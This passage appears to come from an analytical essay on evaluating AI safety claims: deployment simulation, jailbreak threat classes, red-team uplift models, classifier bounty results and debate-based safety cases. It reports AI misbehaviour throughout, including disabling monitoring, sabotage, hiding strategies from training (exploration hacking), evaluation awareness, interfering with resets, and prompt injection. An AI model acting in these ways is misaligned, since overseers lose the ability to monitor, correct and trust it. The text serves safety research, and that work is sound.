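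Calculator hacking is also the best evidence for the audit in step 3. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team later found that a simulated deployment would have exposed it before that release. But the method badly underestimated how often the behaviour occurred two releases after GPT-5.1.

### Two sources of error

A forecast can fail because the simulation doesn't behave like the real product, or because the new model's users start different conversations. Williams and colleagues separated these by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. Apart from sampling noise, any gap between that replay and GPT-5.4's real rate comes from the simulation environment, since the model and the distribution of prefixes are the same. The effect of the prefixes is the gap between replaying GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's traffic and replaying it on its own. The full error is the product of the two ratios:

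$$\frac{r_c(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r_c(5.4)} = \frac{r_c(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r_c(5.4 \to 5.4)} \cdot \frac{r_c(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r_c(5.4)}.$$

The ratios can cancel, so an accurate forecast may contain two large errors. In the categories with the worst forecasts, most of the error came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging, because engineers can fix an environment more easily than they can predict what users will do.

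The researchers suspected that the problem arose because their sampling software differed from the real product's, and they have since changed it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model, reports that replaying GPT-5.5 on its own traffic with the newer version gave rates that differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were still too large to be explained by chance.

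These changes also kept OpenAI from fairly checking its earlier forecasts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) had estimated, for example, that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns would violate the harassment policy before any other safeguard acted. Two months later, the pipeline had changed too much for a fair comparison between such estimates and GPT-5.5's real rates. OpenAI says it will prioritise this comparison in future. Until it does, these published forecasts lack the main advantage of an expected-rate claim, which is that it can be checked against real use.

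### What the sample covers

The main study includes only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out Temporary Chats, employee traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with file attachments, the API through which other companies' software calls the models, and the coding agent Codex. Some of these gaps probably matter, because people may choose a temporary chat for sensitive subjects, and a company that runs agents unattended is likely to do so through the API. A bank can't learn how often an agent will sabotage its code from an accurate forecast for the remaining traffic.

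These claims can also miss rare behaviour. The researchers hypothesised that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT at or above a rate of about 0.003%. This threshold comes from the sample size of 700,000 conversations. In a sample that large, a behaviour with a rate of 0.00286% would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The researchers assumed that their audit catches anything that appears at least ten times and that there are at most ten new kinds of misbehaviour. Under these assumptions, the total chance of missing one is at most 5%.

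The audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new misbehaviour. If the assumptions hold, there was probably none more common than about 1 in 35,000 turns. But the audit could easily have missed a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 50,000 turns, which would happen 2,000 times in a hundred million turns. The assumption about the audit also rests on little evidence, since calculator hacking is the only new behaviour in the study and was fairly common.

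Real conversations have a clear advantage in avoiding evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether complete records of its own behaviour came from real use or a test. They also searched its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that it was in an alignment test and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how people oversee or grade it.

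| | Real use | Simulated deployment | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–27% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The ranges cover six groups of tests, and the zeros in the middle row all come from capability tests. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* traces some of the remarks in real and simulated use to tools that fail or files that change unexpectedly. Matching rates make it less likely that the model was behaving well only because it had noticed a test, but they don't prove that it behaves the same way in both settings.

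### Agents that use tools

Simulation is harder for an agent because its next step depends on files, servers and the results of earlier commands. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the simulation is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model make up the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex, using GPT-5.5 as the agent and GPT-5.4 to simulate its tools.

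The simulator could look at the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their responses, and read-only versions of network services. To measure realism, the researchers showed another model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. This judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had them all, where 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell the two apart.

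The method then had some success with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family. Simulation on internal coding traffic indicated that Sol would take more "severity 3" actions than GPT-5.5. These are actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. When OpenAI monitored Sol's real internal use, it found increases similar in size to those in the simulation.

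OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports simulating GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 internal tasks. Graders flagged 34 of Astra's runs at severity 3 or above, compared with 73 of Sol's. This result is harder to interpret because Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out the tasks on which either model had voiced such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity 3 flags. This helps, but it can't rule out suspicions that the models didn't write down.

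Another problem is that the graders rely on the chain of thought, and the same document reports that Astra's is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Flags may therefore have fallen partly because the graders missed a larger share of the misbehaviour. That's probably not the whole explanation, because Astra also did much better in tests of outcomes such as unauthorised transactions. OpenAI cautions that these simulations are more relevant to internal use than to use by customers, who give the models different work.

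### Forecasts without private logs

Only developers have their users' recent conversations. To see how well outsiders could forecast without them, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 from recent private data. The WildChat result is surprisingly good for prefixes that were two or three years old.

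In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories, using about 100,000 WildChat conversations. They ranked the models within each category by WildChat rate and by real rate, and the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to that in real use. Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought, but hiding it from the grader only increased the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

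The forecast errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, as in the other categories. Much of this is due to the dataset, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user turns and 3% were only a greeting. An outside evaluator could use WildChat to compare chatbots, but not to support a claim about a model that works unattended in a repository.

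Sheahan and Carroll also ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies. Their ranking put 53 of 55 pairs of models in the same order as a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging high-stakes scenarios. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also governs severe misbehaviour, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common failures, such as complying too readily. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right, so the agreement is weak evidence that an average over everyday chats tracks the risk of a disaster.

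### What an average conceals

An accurate average can still be the wrong number for a decision, in part because it counts every flag equally. Astra had fewer flags than Sol overall, but more for searching for credentials. A developer could weight each category by the harm it does, but the total might then depend on events too rare to appear in the sample. Suppose a failure that occurs once in ten million turns does a million times as much harm as a rude reply. It adds as much expected harm as a rude reply in one of every ten turns, yet a simulation of a million conversations will probably not include it.

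An average rate also doesn't show whether failures happen at the same time. Suppose a thousand copies of an agent each serve a different customer, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deleting that customer's data. If the copies fail independently, there is about a 1% chance that at least one customer loses data. If they all run the same flawed plan, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that all thousand customers lose data. The expected number of losses is the same in both cases, but an insurer would treat them as very different risks.

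The rate can be much higher for a small group of people than for everyone else. GPT-5.4 reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 of every 100,000 turns. If one turn in a thousand comes from someone expressing such beliefs, the rate for those people is about 5%. The rate can also be much higher on unusual tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute designed the scenario around known incidents, and Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, so 12% isn't a forecast for real use. But a 12% rate on one rare kind of task is compatible with a severity 3 rate of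 0.06% across employees' ordinary work.

A rate can also go out of date while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates and found that, for the median category, rates varied more within one model's deployment than they changed from one model to the next. The reverse was true for the categories that varied most. OpenAI changed its system prompts during these periods, so users may not account for all of the variation. The researchers suggest sampling only the most recent traffic, which should help with gradual drift but can't help when a new tool allows conversations that weren't possible before.

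Suppose a developer has shown that the average rate is at most ε over one distribution of use. If a share s of use then moves to contexts absent from that distribution, while the rest keeps its old mix, the developer can conclude only that the average is at most (1 − s)ε + s. With ε at 1 in 100,000, moving 1% of use to new contexts raises that limit to about 1 in 100.

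## Claims about the worst case within a defined class of attackers

Attackers search for contexts that make a model behave badly and that ordinary users would come across only by accident. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) at the UK's AI Security Institute. When an AI tool refused to help them make a lethal mixture, they sent it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them instructions. An attack that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse is called a jailbreak.

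An average over ordinary use gives little idea of how long such a search takes. In the earlier example of a model with ten bad contexts in a million, an attacker who can try a thousand contexts a minute will find the first bad one after about an hour and a half, on average. The attacker then succeeds every time by reusing that context and can share it with others.

Averages over known attacks have the same weakness. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a real improvement, but an attacker needs only one method from the remaining 8.5%, or one that the evaluations don't include.

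A bounded worst-case claim covers only the attackers in a stated threat class. It is more modest than a claim that no attacker can succeed, which would almost certainly be false. The evidence against that broader claim includes the existence proofs for harmful prompts and the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, according to which the institute's experts had found a universal jailbreak (one that works across a range of malicious requests) for every system they had tested.

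### What defines a threat class

| Parameter | Weaker attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Types into a public app | Holds a copy of the weights |
| Knowledge | Sees only the replies | Knows how the safeguards work |
| Skill | Has never attacked a model | Does it for a living |
| Time | One evening | Several months |
| Attempts | A few before a ban | Unlimited |
| Money | $50 | $30,000 |

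These parameters overlap, since money can buy time, skill and fresh accounts. Access probably matters most. According to the UK AI Security Institute, anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any separate monitoring models. A worst-case claim about a model that runs on a company's servers therefore stops applying if someone steals the weights.

Changing only the attacker's budget can make a claim true or false. Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI security nonprofit, combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques and ran 1,500 attacks against each of four models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at roughly $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Suppose that $278 is an average and that each dollar buys the same chance of success. An attacker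 would then have about a 9% chance of finding one for Gemini with $25, 59% with $250 and 97% with $1,000. If the developer accepts a 10% chance, the claim is true for the attacker with $25 and false for the other two, although the model, the techniques and the forbidden requests are the same.

The same search cost more than $14,200 and found nothing on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI calls its standard a floor, and other testers had more success against GPT-5.6. Penligent, a security vendor, reports from OpenAI's documents that the UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch, some within hours. The institute's experts had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning they could see part of how the system worked. The two results are compatible because these experts and someone combining public techniques belong to different threat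 classes.

A safeguard that stops every novice may barely slow down a nation state, and which attackers matter depends on the harm. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the main biological concern is novices who want to make known threats, while the cyber scenarios include mid-tier nation states attacking industrial systems.

### What cryptographers can prove

Cryptographers make worst-case claims that cover even attackers nobody has encountered. Under a typical theorem, any attacker who can run at most t steps of computation has at most an ε chance of breaking a scheme. The proof is usually a reduction, which turns any successful attacker into a method for solving a mathematical problem, such as factoring a very large number, in not much more time. Mathematicians have looked for a fast way to factor such numbers for decades without finding one, so there is good reason to think that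 no such attacker exists. The claim covers even attackers who know everything about the scheme except a secret key.

No such reduction exists for jailbreaks of language models. Someone who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon hasn't solved a problem that mathematicians believe to be hard, so the developer can't treat mathematicians' failure to solve such problems as evidence that jailbreaks are hard. A successful break is also harder to define. A forged signature either passes the check or fails it, but deciding whether a reply gives harmful help takes judgment, and developers often use another model to decide.

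Cryptographers can also make an attacker's work much harder by using a slightly longer key, which adds very little work for honest users. Nobody knows of a parameter like key length for language models, and in Wolf and colleagues' mixture model, making the bad character much rarer barely lengthens the attack.

### Certificates for small changes

Certified robustness gives up generality about attackers in exchange for a proof about one particular system. It began with image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. A common method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the picture and takes the most common label. If at least a share p of noisy copies would get that label, with p above one half, then no change to the picture smaller than

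$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is its ordinary Euclidean length. With σ at 0.5 and p at 0.99, R is about 1.16. The guarantee holds because a small change to the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the votes stay the same. It covers every attacker who stays within that distance, however clever.

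Text has no obvious equivalent of a slight change in pixel brightness. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that continuous noise isn't well defined for discrete words. A defender also has to keep the application's own instructions intact and can vary only the user's text. Instead of adding noise, researchers have deleted words or substituted synonyms. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, describe earlier certificates of this kind as loose and computationally demanding. They report tighter bounds after filtering out altered texts whose meaning has changed too much. But a guarantee about synonyms covers very little of what an attacker might write.

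Jailbreak certificates also depend on assumptions about the attack. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) credits the first such certificate to SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters copies of a prompt. SmoothLLM's proof assumes that an attack always fails once enough of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* weakens "always" to "with high probability", which is more believable, but the assumption still fits attacks that depend on an exact string of characters much better than attacks that depend on the prompt's meaning, because meaning can survive many typos.

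The deeper problem is that attackers don't have to stay close to a particular prompt. A small change to a picture of a stop sign leaves it a picture of a stop sign, so it makes sense to guarantee that a classifier's label will stay the same under every small change. In text, adding "not" to an instruction can reverse its meaning, while two requests in entirely different words can mean the same thing. Until somebody finds a measure of distance that captures what attackers can do with language, a proof about nearby prompts will leave out most of the threat class.

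### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

Without a proof, developers pay people to attack the system and estimate from the results what real attackers could do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to turn this into an argument about risk. Its hypothetical developer has a model that could meaningfully help someone cause large-scale harm, so the safety case must depend on the safeguards. The threat class consists of novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A misuse attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

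Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-team members try to get them answered, and graders score each answer from 0 for no help to 1 for as much help as the unguarded model gives. This produces a curve for each member, relating time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled. Banning members' accounts would interrupt the search, so the developer instead adds time to a member's total for each ban they would have received. The added time is based on how long a separate team needs to get around the identity checks.

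An "uplift model" then converts the curves into risk. If novices make a attempts a year and each success does damage D, the expected annual damage is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt,$$

where p(t) is the chance of success after time t and f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to invest. Safeguards make p(t) rise later. If a novice makes Q requests per unit of time, and evading the safeguards for r requests takes an extra E(r), then

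$$p_{\text{guarded}}\!\left(\tfrac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{unguarded}}\!\left(\tfrac{r}{Q}\right).$$

For example, suppose 100 novices a year make an attempt. With the unguarded model, anyone who makes ten requests a day for 30 days has a 5% chance of success, and anyone who gives up earlier has no chance. If 40% last that long, the expected number of successes is two a year. Suppose the red team needs 60 days to get those 300 requests past the safeguards. That brings a novice's total to 90 days, and if only 4% persist for that long, the expected number of successes drops to 0.2 a year. To find the model's contribution, the developer subtracts the damage that would be expected if nobody had released it.

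This is weaker than a bound on every attacker in the class, because the integral averages over novices. The safety case therefore requires red-team members to be more competent than novices on average. But one unusually gifted or lucky novice could find a universal jailbreak and post it online, which would reduce everyone's evasion time at once. Clymer and colleagues address this by continuing the red-teaming after release and simulating a sudden collapse of the safeguards. In their example simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that reacts within one month is in time.

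The delay exists only because the harm they consider takes a long time to cause. They acknowledge that the argument is difficult to make when a few requests are enough, and they call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. That description seems fair, but unlike a bare count of red-team hours, the model shows which numbers the developer would have to defend.

### Anthropic's classifiers and the people who attacked them

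Such exercises focus mostly on universal jailbreaks because serious misuse takes many steps. OpenAI expects meaningful help with a cyberattack to take dozens to hundreds of turns, and an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each turn will work slowly and get worse results.

Anthropic has tested its defences against universal jailbreaks in several large exercises. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, trained from a written set of rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The red-teamers were recruited through a bounty programme on HackerOne, a platform that pays people to find security flaws. Anthropic gave them ten target questions and told them how the system was built. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), and the paper concludes that the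 classifiers withstood universal jailbreaks.

This design did less well in further testing. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, had red-teamers attack a version of it and three successors, this time with eight target questions. An attack counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

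| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads input and output together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found no universal jailbreak. It refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so the result can't be explained by it refusing most requests.

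Cunningham and colleagues call the production version the most robust of the four. They may well be right, but the counts are small. If an attempt on it were as likely to yield a high-risk attack as an attempt on the third system, red-teamers would still have found at most one such attack about 48% of the time. At the first system's rate, they would have found at most one about 12% of the time. Both figures are based on treating attempts as independent, which they aren't, because people learn from their failures. The bounty, the questions and the guarded model also changed between some of the tests.

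Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but according to a footnote, expert red-teamers outside the programme found one, using automated tools and substantial effort. A developer who had only the bounty results could have claimed in good faith, but wrongly, that the system resisted expert attackers.

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to break a model's safeguards. In tests of two leading systems released six months apart, they broke the earlier one's safeguards against biological misuse in ten minutes, using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than seven hours and a new attack for the later one. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer. Progress is uneven, however. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, reports times ranging from about 30 minutes for some providers' latest models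 to about five hours for others', and says that some kinds of request are much less protected than others.

More recent results are in the same range. The Star reports that the red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in spring 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. Needing seven hours is a serious obstacle for someone with an evening to spare, but not for a criminal group with a month. The institute has also announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which could further reduce the human time needed.

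### What a failed search is worth

One successful attack by a member of the threat class refutes a claim that none can succeed. If the claim allows a small chance ε of success, it takes a few successes to show that the chance is higher. A search that finds no successful attack never proves the claim, and supports it only to the extent that the searchers had the skill, access, tools and motivation of the attackers they stood in for.

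Clymer and colleagues list conditions that would make it credible that the hired testers resemble real attackers. The developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards and pays them large sums for success. They hold no shares in the company, because a shareholder might prefer to find nothing. They get at least the information and resources that a novice would have, including money to buy jailbreaks on black markets. Apart from the same patching that real users would face, the developer doesn't train the safeguards on the testers' attempts, because the system might then learn to stop only these people.

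The number of attackers matters as well as their skill. Suppose each attacker in the class has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a universal jailbreak, independently of the others. A red team of 200 equally skilled people would then find none about 82% of the time. If 10,000 such people try after release, at least one will almost certainly succeed, and the rest can copy the method. Limiting each attacker's chance of success therefore doesn't limit what the attackers can do collectively, so for attacks that spread easily, the class needs to include the whole group as well as each individual.

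Automated searches can try more attacks than any bounty programme. OpenAI reports spending more than 700,000 GPU-hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. This is strong evidence against the kinds of attack such a search can generate, but it may be little evidence against attacks that only a person would think of. For Astra, OpenAI both repeated jailbreaks found in earlier testing and ran new automated searches. The repeated attacks show whether those jailbreaks are still blocked, while only the new searches provide evidence about attackers who have yet to try anything.

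A successful attack by someone outside the class doesn't directly refute the claim. If an expert with inside knowledge breaks a system in seven hours, a novice without that knowledge may still fail. But Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that is automatic or trivial for a person to apply, so an expert needs to find it only once. After that, a claim about novices depends on whether they can get the expert's method before the developer fixes the weakness.

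### A tendency or a weak spot

People disagree about whether these claims concern propensities. On one view, a model that explains how to make a weapon after a clever prompt has a tendency to do so in that context, and the attacker only found that context. This fits the definition of p(c), because the attacker's words are part of c. On the opposing view, the attack shows a lack of robustness. An employee who gives a password to a convincing impostor is gullible, but we wouldn't say that they tend to betray their employer.

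Neither "mistake" nor "tendency" describes every jailbreak. One attack may deceive a model about what it is being asked to do, so that the model makes a mistake. Another may persuade a model to help with something it correctly identifies as harmful, which looks much more like a tendency. A third may reveal a weakness in an outside classifier, because the model was always willing to answer and only the classifier blocked it.

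Some evidence supports the robustness view. The UK AI Security Institute found almost no correlation between models' capability and their resistance to attacks (R² = 0.097), and attributes differences in resistance mostly to the effort developers put into defences. The same model can also resist attacks much better on biology than on other subjects. That variation looks more like uneven protection than a general willingness to help criminals, although a tendency to help could also be specific to a subject.

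Tests without an attacker give different results. In an evaluation that OpenAI summarises, the UK institute gave GPT-5.6 Sol ordinary AI safety research to do and confirmed no case of sabotage. When testers deliberately placed the model in the middle of work where sabotage had already begun, it actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs. The model suspected it was being tested in 3.2% of the ordinary runs and 9% of the others, so the low rates are only moderately reassuring. Still, they make it implausible that a model that experts can jailbreak within hours must also be inclined to sabotage its users' work.

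Whether a failure is labelled a propensity makes no difference to a claim about one stated threat class, because the harm is the same either way. The label matters when a developer wants to apply a result from one setting to another. If the failure requires a skilled attacker, restricting the model to trusted employees should remove most of the risk. But if the attack exposed a tendency that milder contexts can also bring out, trusted employees may trigger it by accident.

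Restricting who can use a model doesn't keep out every attacker, though. A coding agent reads files and web pages that strangers wrote, and some may contain instructions meant to take control of it (prompt injection). On one of OpenAI's prompt injection tests, which covers search and function calls, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910, up from 0.423 for GPT-5.1. A bank that lets only its own staff use the agent still needs a worst-case claim that covers anyone who can write something the agent will read.

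## Claims that hold only if stated assumptions hold

A bank could reduce its exposure to prompt injection by letting a coding agent read only files that the bank's own staff wrote. The developer could then make the conditional claim that the agent won't sabotage the bank's code as long as nothing from outside reaches the agent.

Every guarantee in engineering has conditions, so it is normal for a claim about a model to have them. A bridge will carry forty-tonne lorries if the steel is the grade the engineer ordered and somebody replaces the corroded bolts. Other claims about models have conditions too, even when nobody writes them down. A forecast of how often a chatbot will lie assumes that people keep using it in roughly the same way, and a claim that novices can't jailbreak a model assumes that nobody steals its weights.

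If the conditions are written down, other people know what to check. The bank's security team can't judge whether a neural network tends to sabotage code, but it can find out whether outside files reach the agent. The developer can study the model but can't see the bank's network. If the bank later connects the agent to its email, anybody who has read the list will know that the claim no longer applies.

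### A safety case built on debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) work out what a conditional claim would need when people can't easily judge a model's work. In their hypothetical case, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman model to do AI research in an offline datacentre. Developers send it a question that would take a person one or two weeks to answer. The model works for perhaps twelve hours and sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. The main worry is that the model will sabotage the research, for example by faking data.

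The company trains the model through debate. Two copies argue over an answer, a simulated human judge decides which is right, and the company rewards them accordingly. A whole argument may be too long to judge, so the debaters narrow the dispute one step at a time and the judge rules only on the last step. In the version Buhl and colleagues consider, one debater breaks its answer into smaller claims and the other assigns each of them a probability. The aim is to stop a debater from winning with an argument whose flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time.

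Honesty here means giving correct answers. The safety case depends on the claims that training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play, and that a model playing this well is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases. It also depends on the claims that further training during deployment keeps that fraction below a slightly higher limit, ε, and that a model with this error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting. So it combines an expected-rate claim about errors with an argument that the rate is low enough to prevent such an outcome.

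| Claim | Support | Still assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Training brings both debaters close to their best play | Simpler games of this type are quick to solve, and the developer could check that gains from training have levelled off | The debaters don't hide good strategies; ordinary training can find the best play |
| Near best play, at most ε′ of answers are wrong | Theory for debaters with unlimited computing power, and a new protocol for realistic ones | Judges make few systematic errors; small changes in probabilities don't flip the answer |
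| The error rate stays below ε in deployment | Training continues with the same reward | Updates come often enough; they reach every copy |
| An error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome | The datacentre is offline, and developers reset it after each run | Sabotage takes many bad actions; runs can't coordinate |

The least supported assumption is that the debaters don't hide good strategies. A model could hide an argument from people by never trying it in training, since it would then never be rewarded for the argument or learn to use it. This is called exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues say they don't currently know how to rule it out. They also call it "mostly a hunch" that this is the main way training could settle on the wrong strategy, and they leave that part of their diagram without evidence.

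Nobody can measure the error rate ε′, because the method exists for questions whose answers people can't check. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with an imaginary procedure, far too large to run, that expands every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge rule on every branch. They need a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, and a reason to think that the procedure's answers are nearly always true. The procedure could fail on questions that researchers settle by experience more than by argument, such as which project looks promising. It could also accept a false conclusion if a debater used the same word in different senses in different branches.

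Experiments offer limited support. Debate has helped judges reach correct answers when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but it hasn't done so when everyone had much the same information. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques, though they hope better techniques could strengthen it.

### Why a small error rate might be tolerable

Even if the model is nearly always right after training, it may behave differently in deployment. The company therefore holds a debate on every answer and action and retrains the model at regular intervals. The model can still act badly before retraining corrects it, so this works only where a few bad actions do little damage.

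Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions before retraining, and T the total number of decisions. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the total loss, compared with that of an aligned system, would grow no faster than

$$\rho k\sqrt{T}+\rho\varepsilon' T.$$

Dividing by T gives an average loss per decision of roughly ρk/√T + ρε′. The first term shrinks as the deployment goes on, because retraining corrects the model's drift, but the second does not. If training can't remove the last errors, the company can make them tolerable only by keeping ρ small.

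Buhl and colleagues suppose that each remaining error does as much harm as the setting allows, as if the model were choosing its errors to cause damage. They then ask whether the model can commit enough bad actions in one run to sabotage the research. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, each has a 1% chance of being bad, and effective sabotage takes 30 bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of at least 30 in a single run is less than one in a million.

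Independence is a large assumption about a model that may be scheming. A model that averages ten bad actions per run could take 30 in every third run and none in the others, and it would then sabotage a third of its papers. The company would catch some of these, since it debates each finished paper several times and uses it only if it passes every time. Buhl and colleagues say their argument works only if runs can't coordinate, which is why the company resets the datacentre. They add that a model might interfere with the reset, or that copies might coordinate without communicating because they are the same model.

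### Proofs about a model of the world

The proposal known as guaranteed safe AI aims for a proof instead of a tolerable error rate. Dalrymple and colleagues, who set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), want developers to write a world model, which is a mathematical description of how an AI's actions affect its surroundings. They also want a safety specification that says which effects are acceptable. A program called a verifier would then produce a proof that the AI π meets the specification φ in the world model W, or a bound on the chance that it doesn't:

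$$P_W(\pi \text{ violates } \varphi)\le\varepsilon.$$

The subscript W means that this is a probability within the world model. The real chance of harm is that low only if the world model includes every way harm can happen. For example, suppose the specification forbids the loss of customer data, and in the world model data can disappear only through a delete command. The verifier proves that the agent never issues one. But if the bank's backup script overwrites old files when the disk is full, an agent that fills the disk will destroy data even though the proof is correct.

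Within the world model, the proof covers contexts that nobody has tested. It also turns much of the uncertainty about an unreadable network into uncertainty about a document that engineers can read and criticise. That seems an improvement for a system that controls a chemical plant, since engineers already have decent models of chemical plants. The approach is much less promising for an agent that writes emails, because the world model would have to predict how people respond to them. To rule out code sabotage, someone would have to write a specification that either separates planted flaws from ordinary mistakes or forbids both.

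### Stating the domain in advance

Engineers of automated driving systems state conditions more modestly. Each system has an operational design domain, the engineering body SAE International's term for the conditions in which the system is designed to work. These may include road type, area, speed, weather and time of day. Engineers also have to decide what happens when conditions move outside the domain. If fog does this, some systems prompt the driver to take over, while more automated ones must bring the car to a safe stop themselves.

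The developer of the bank's agent could similarly list the repositories, tools and users that its claim covers. But while a car can measure its position and the visibility, no existing sensor detects whether a request differs from the tested ones in a way that matters. For example, a company's name in a file header may trigger a planted flaw but look harmless to the people who drew up the list. A safe stop is also harder to define for an agent that is halfway through moving a database. Unlike a car, an agent may extend its own surroundings beyond the listed domain by installing a package.

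In *Institutional Red-Teaming* (July 2026), Chen proposed a way to certify the rules under which several agents work together. The method changes one rule and keeps the agents, their goals and the task the same, so that any change in behaviour comes from the rule. The test is a game in which three agents must jointly contribute enough resources to reach a target. If they fall short, a rule determines which of them the game eliminates. Elimination stands in for something like shutting an agent down. Chen ran 33,924 games with seven language models, five rules and 228 combinations of resources and targets.

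Changing only the rule moved the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. For six of the models, the safest rule on average was to eliminate nobody until the end, and then everybody if the target had not been reached. For Gemini 3 Pro, the safest rule was to eliminate the richest agent after each failed round, which was the least safe rule for four other models. Someone who certified a rule with one model and then switched to another could therefore end up with the least safe rule for the new model.

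The wording of a rule also mattered. When the rule told agents running GPT-5.1 that the poorest would be eliminated, one of the poorest agents was lost in 81% of one-round games. When Chen deleted the sentence saying who would be eliminated but kept the payoffs the same, the figure fell to 22%. It rose to 65% in three-round games without that sentence, because the agents worked out the rule from who disappeared. A certificate that depended on hiding who would be eliminated would therefore be much less reliable in a longer game.

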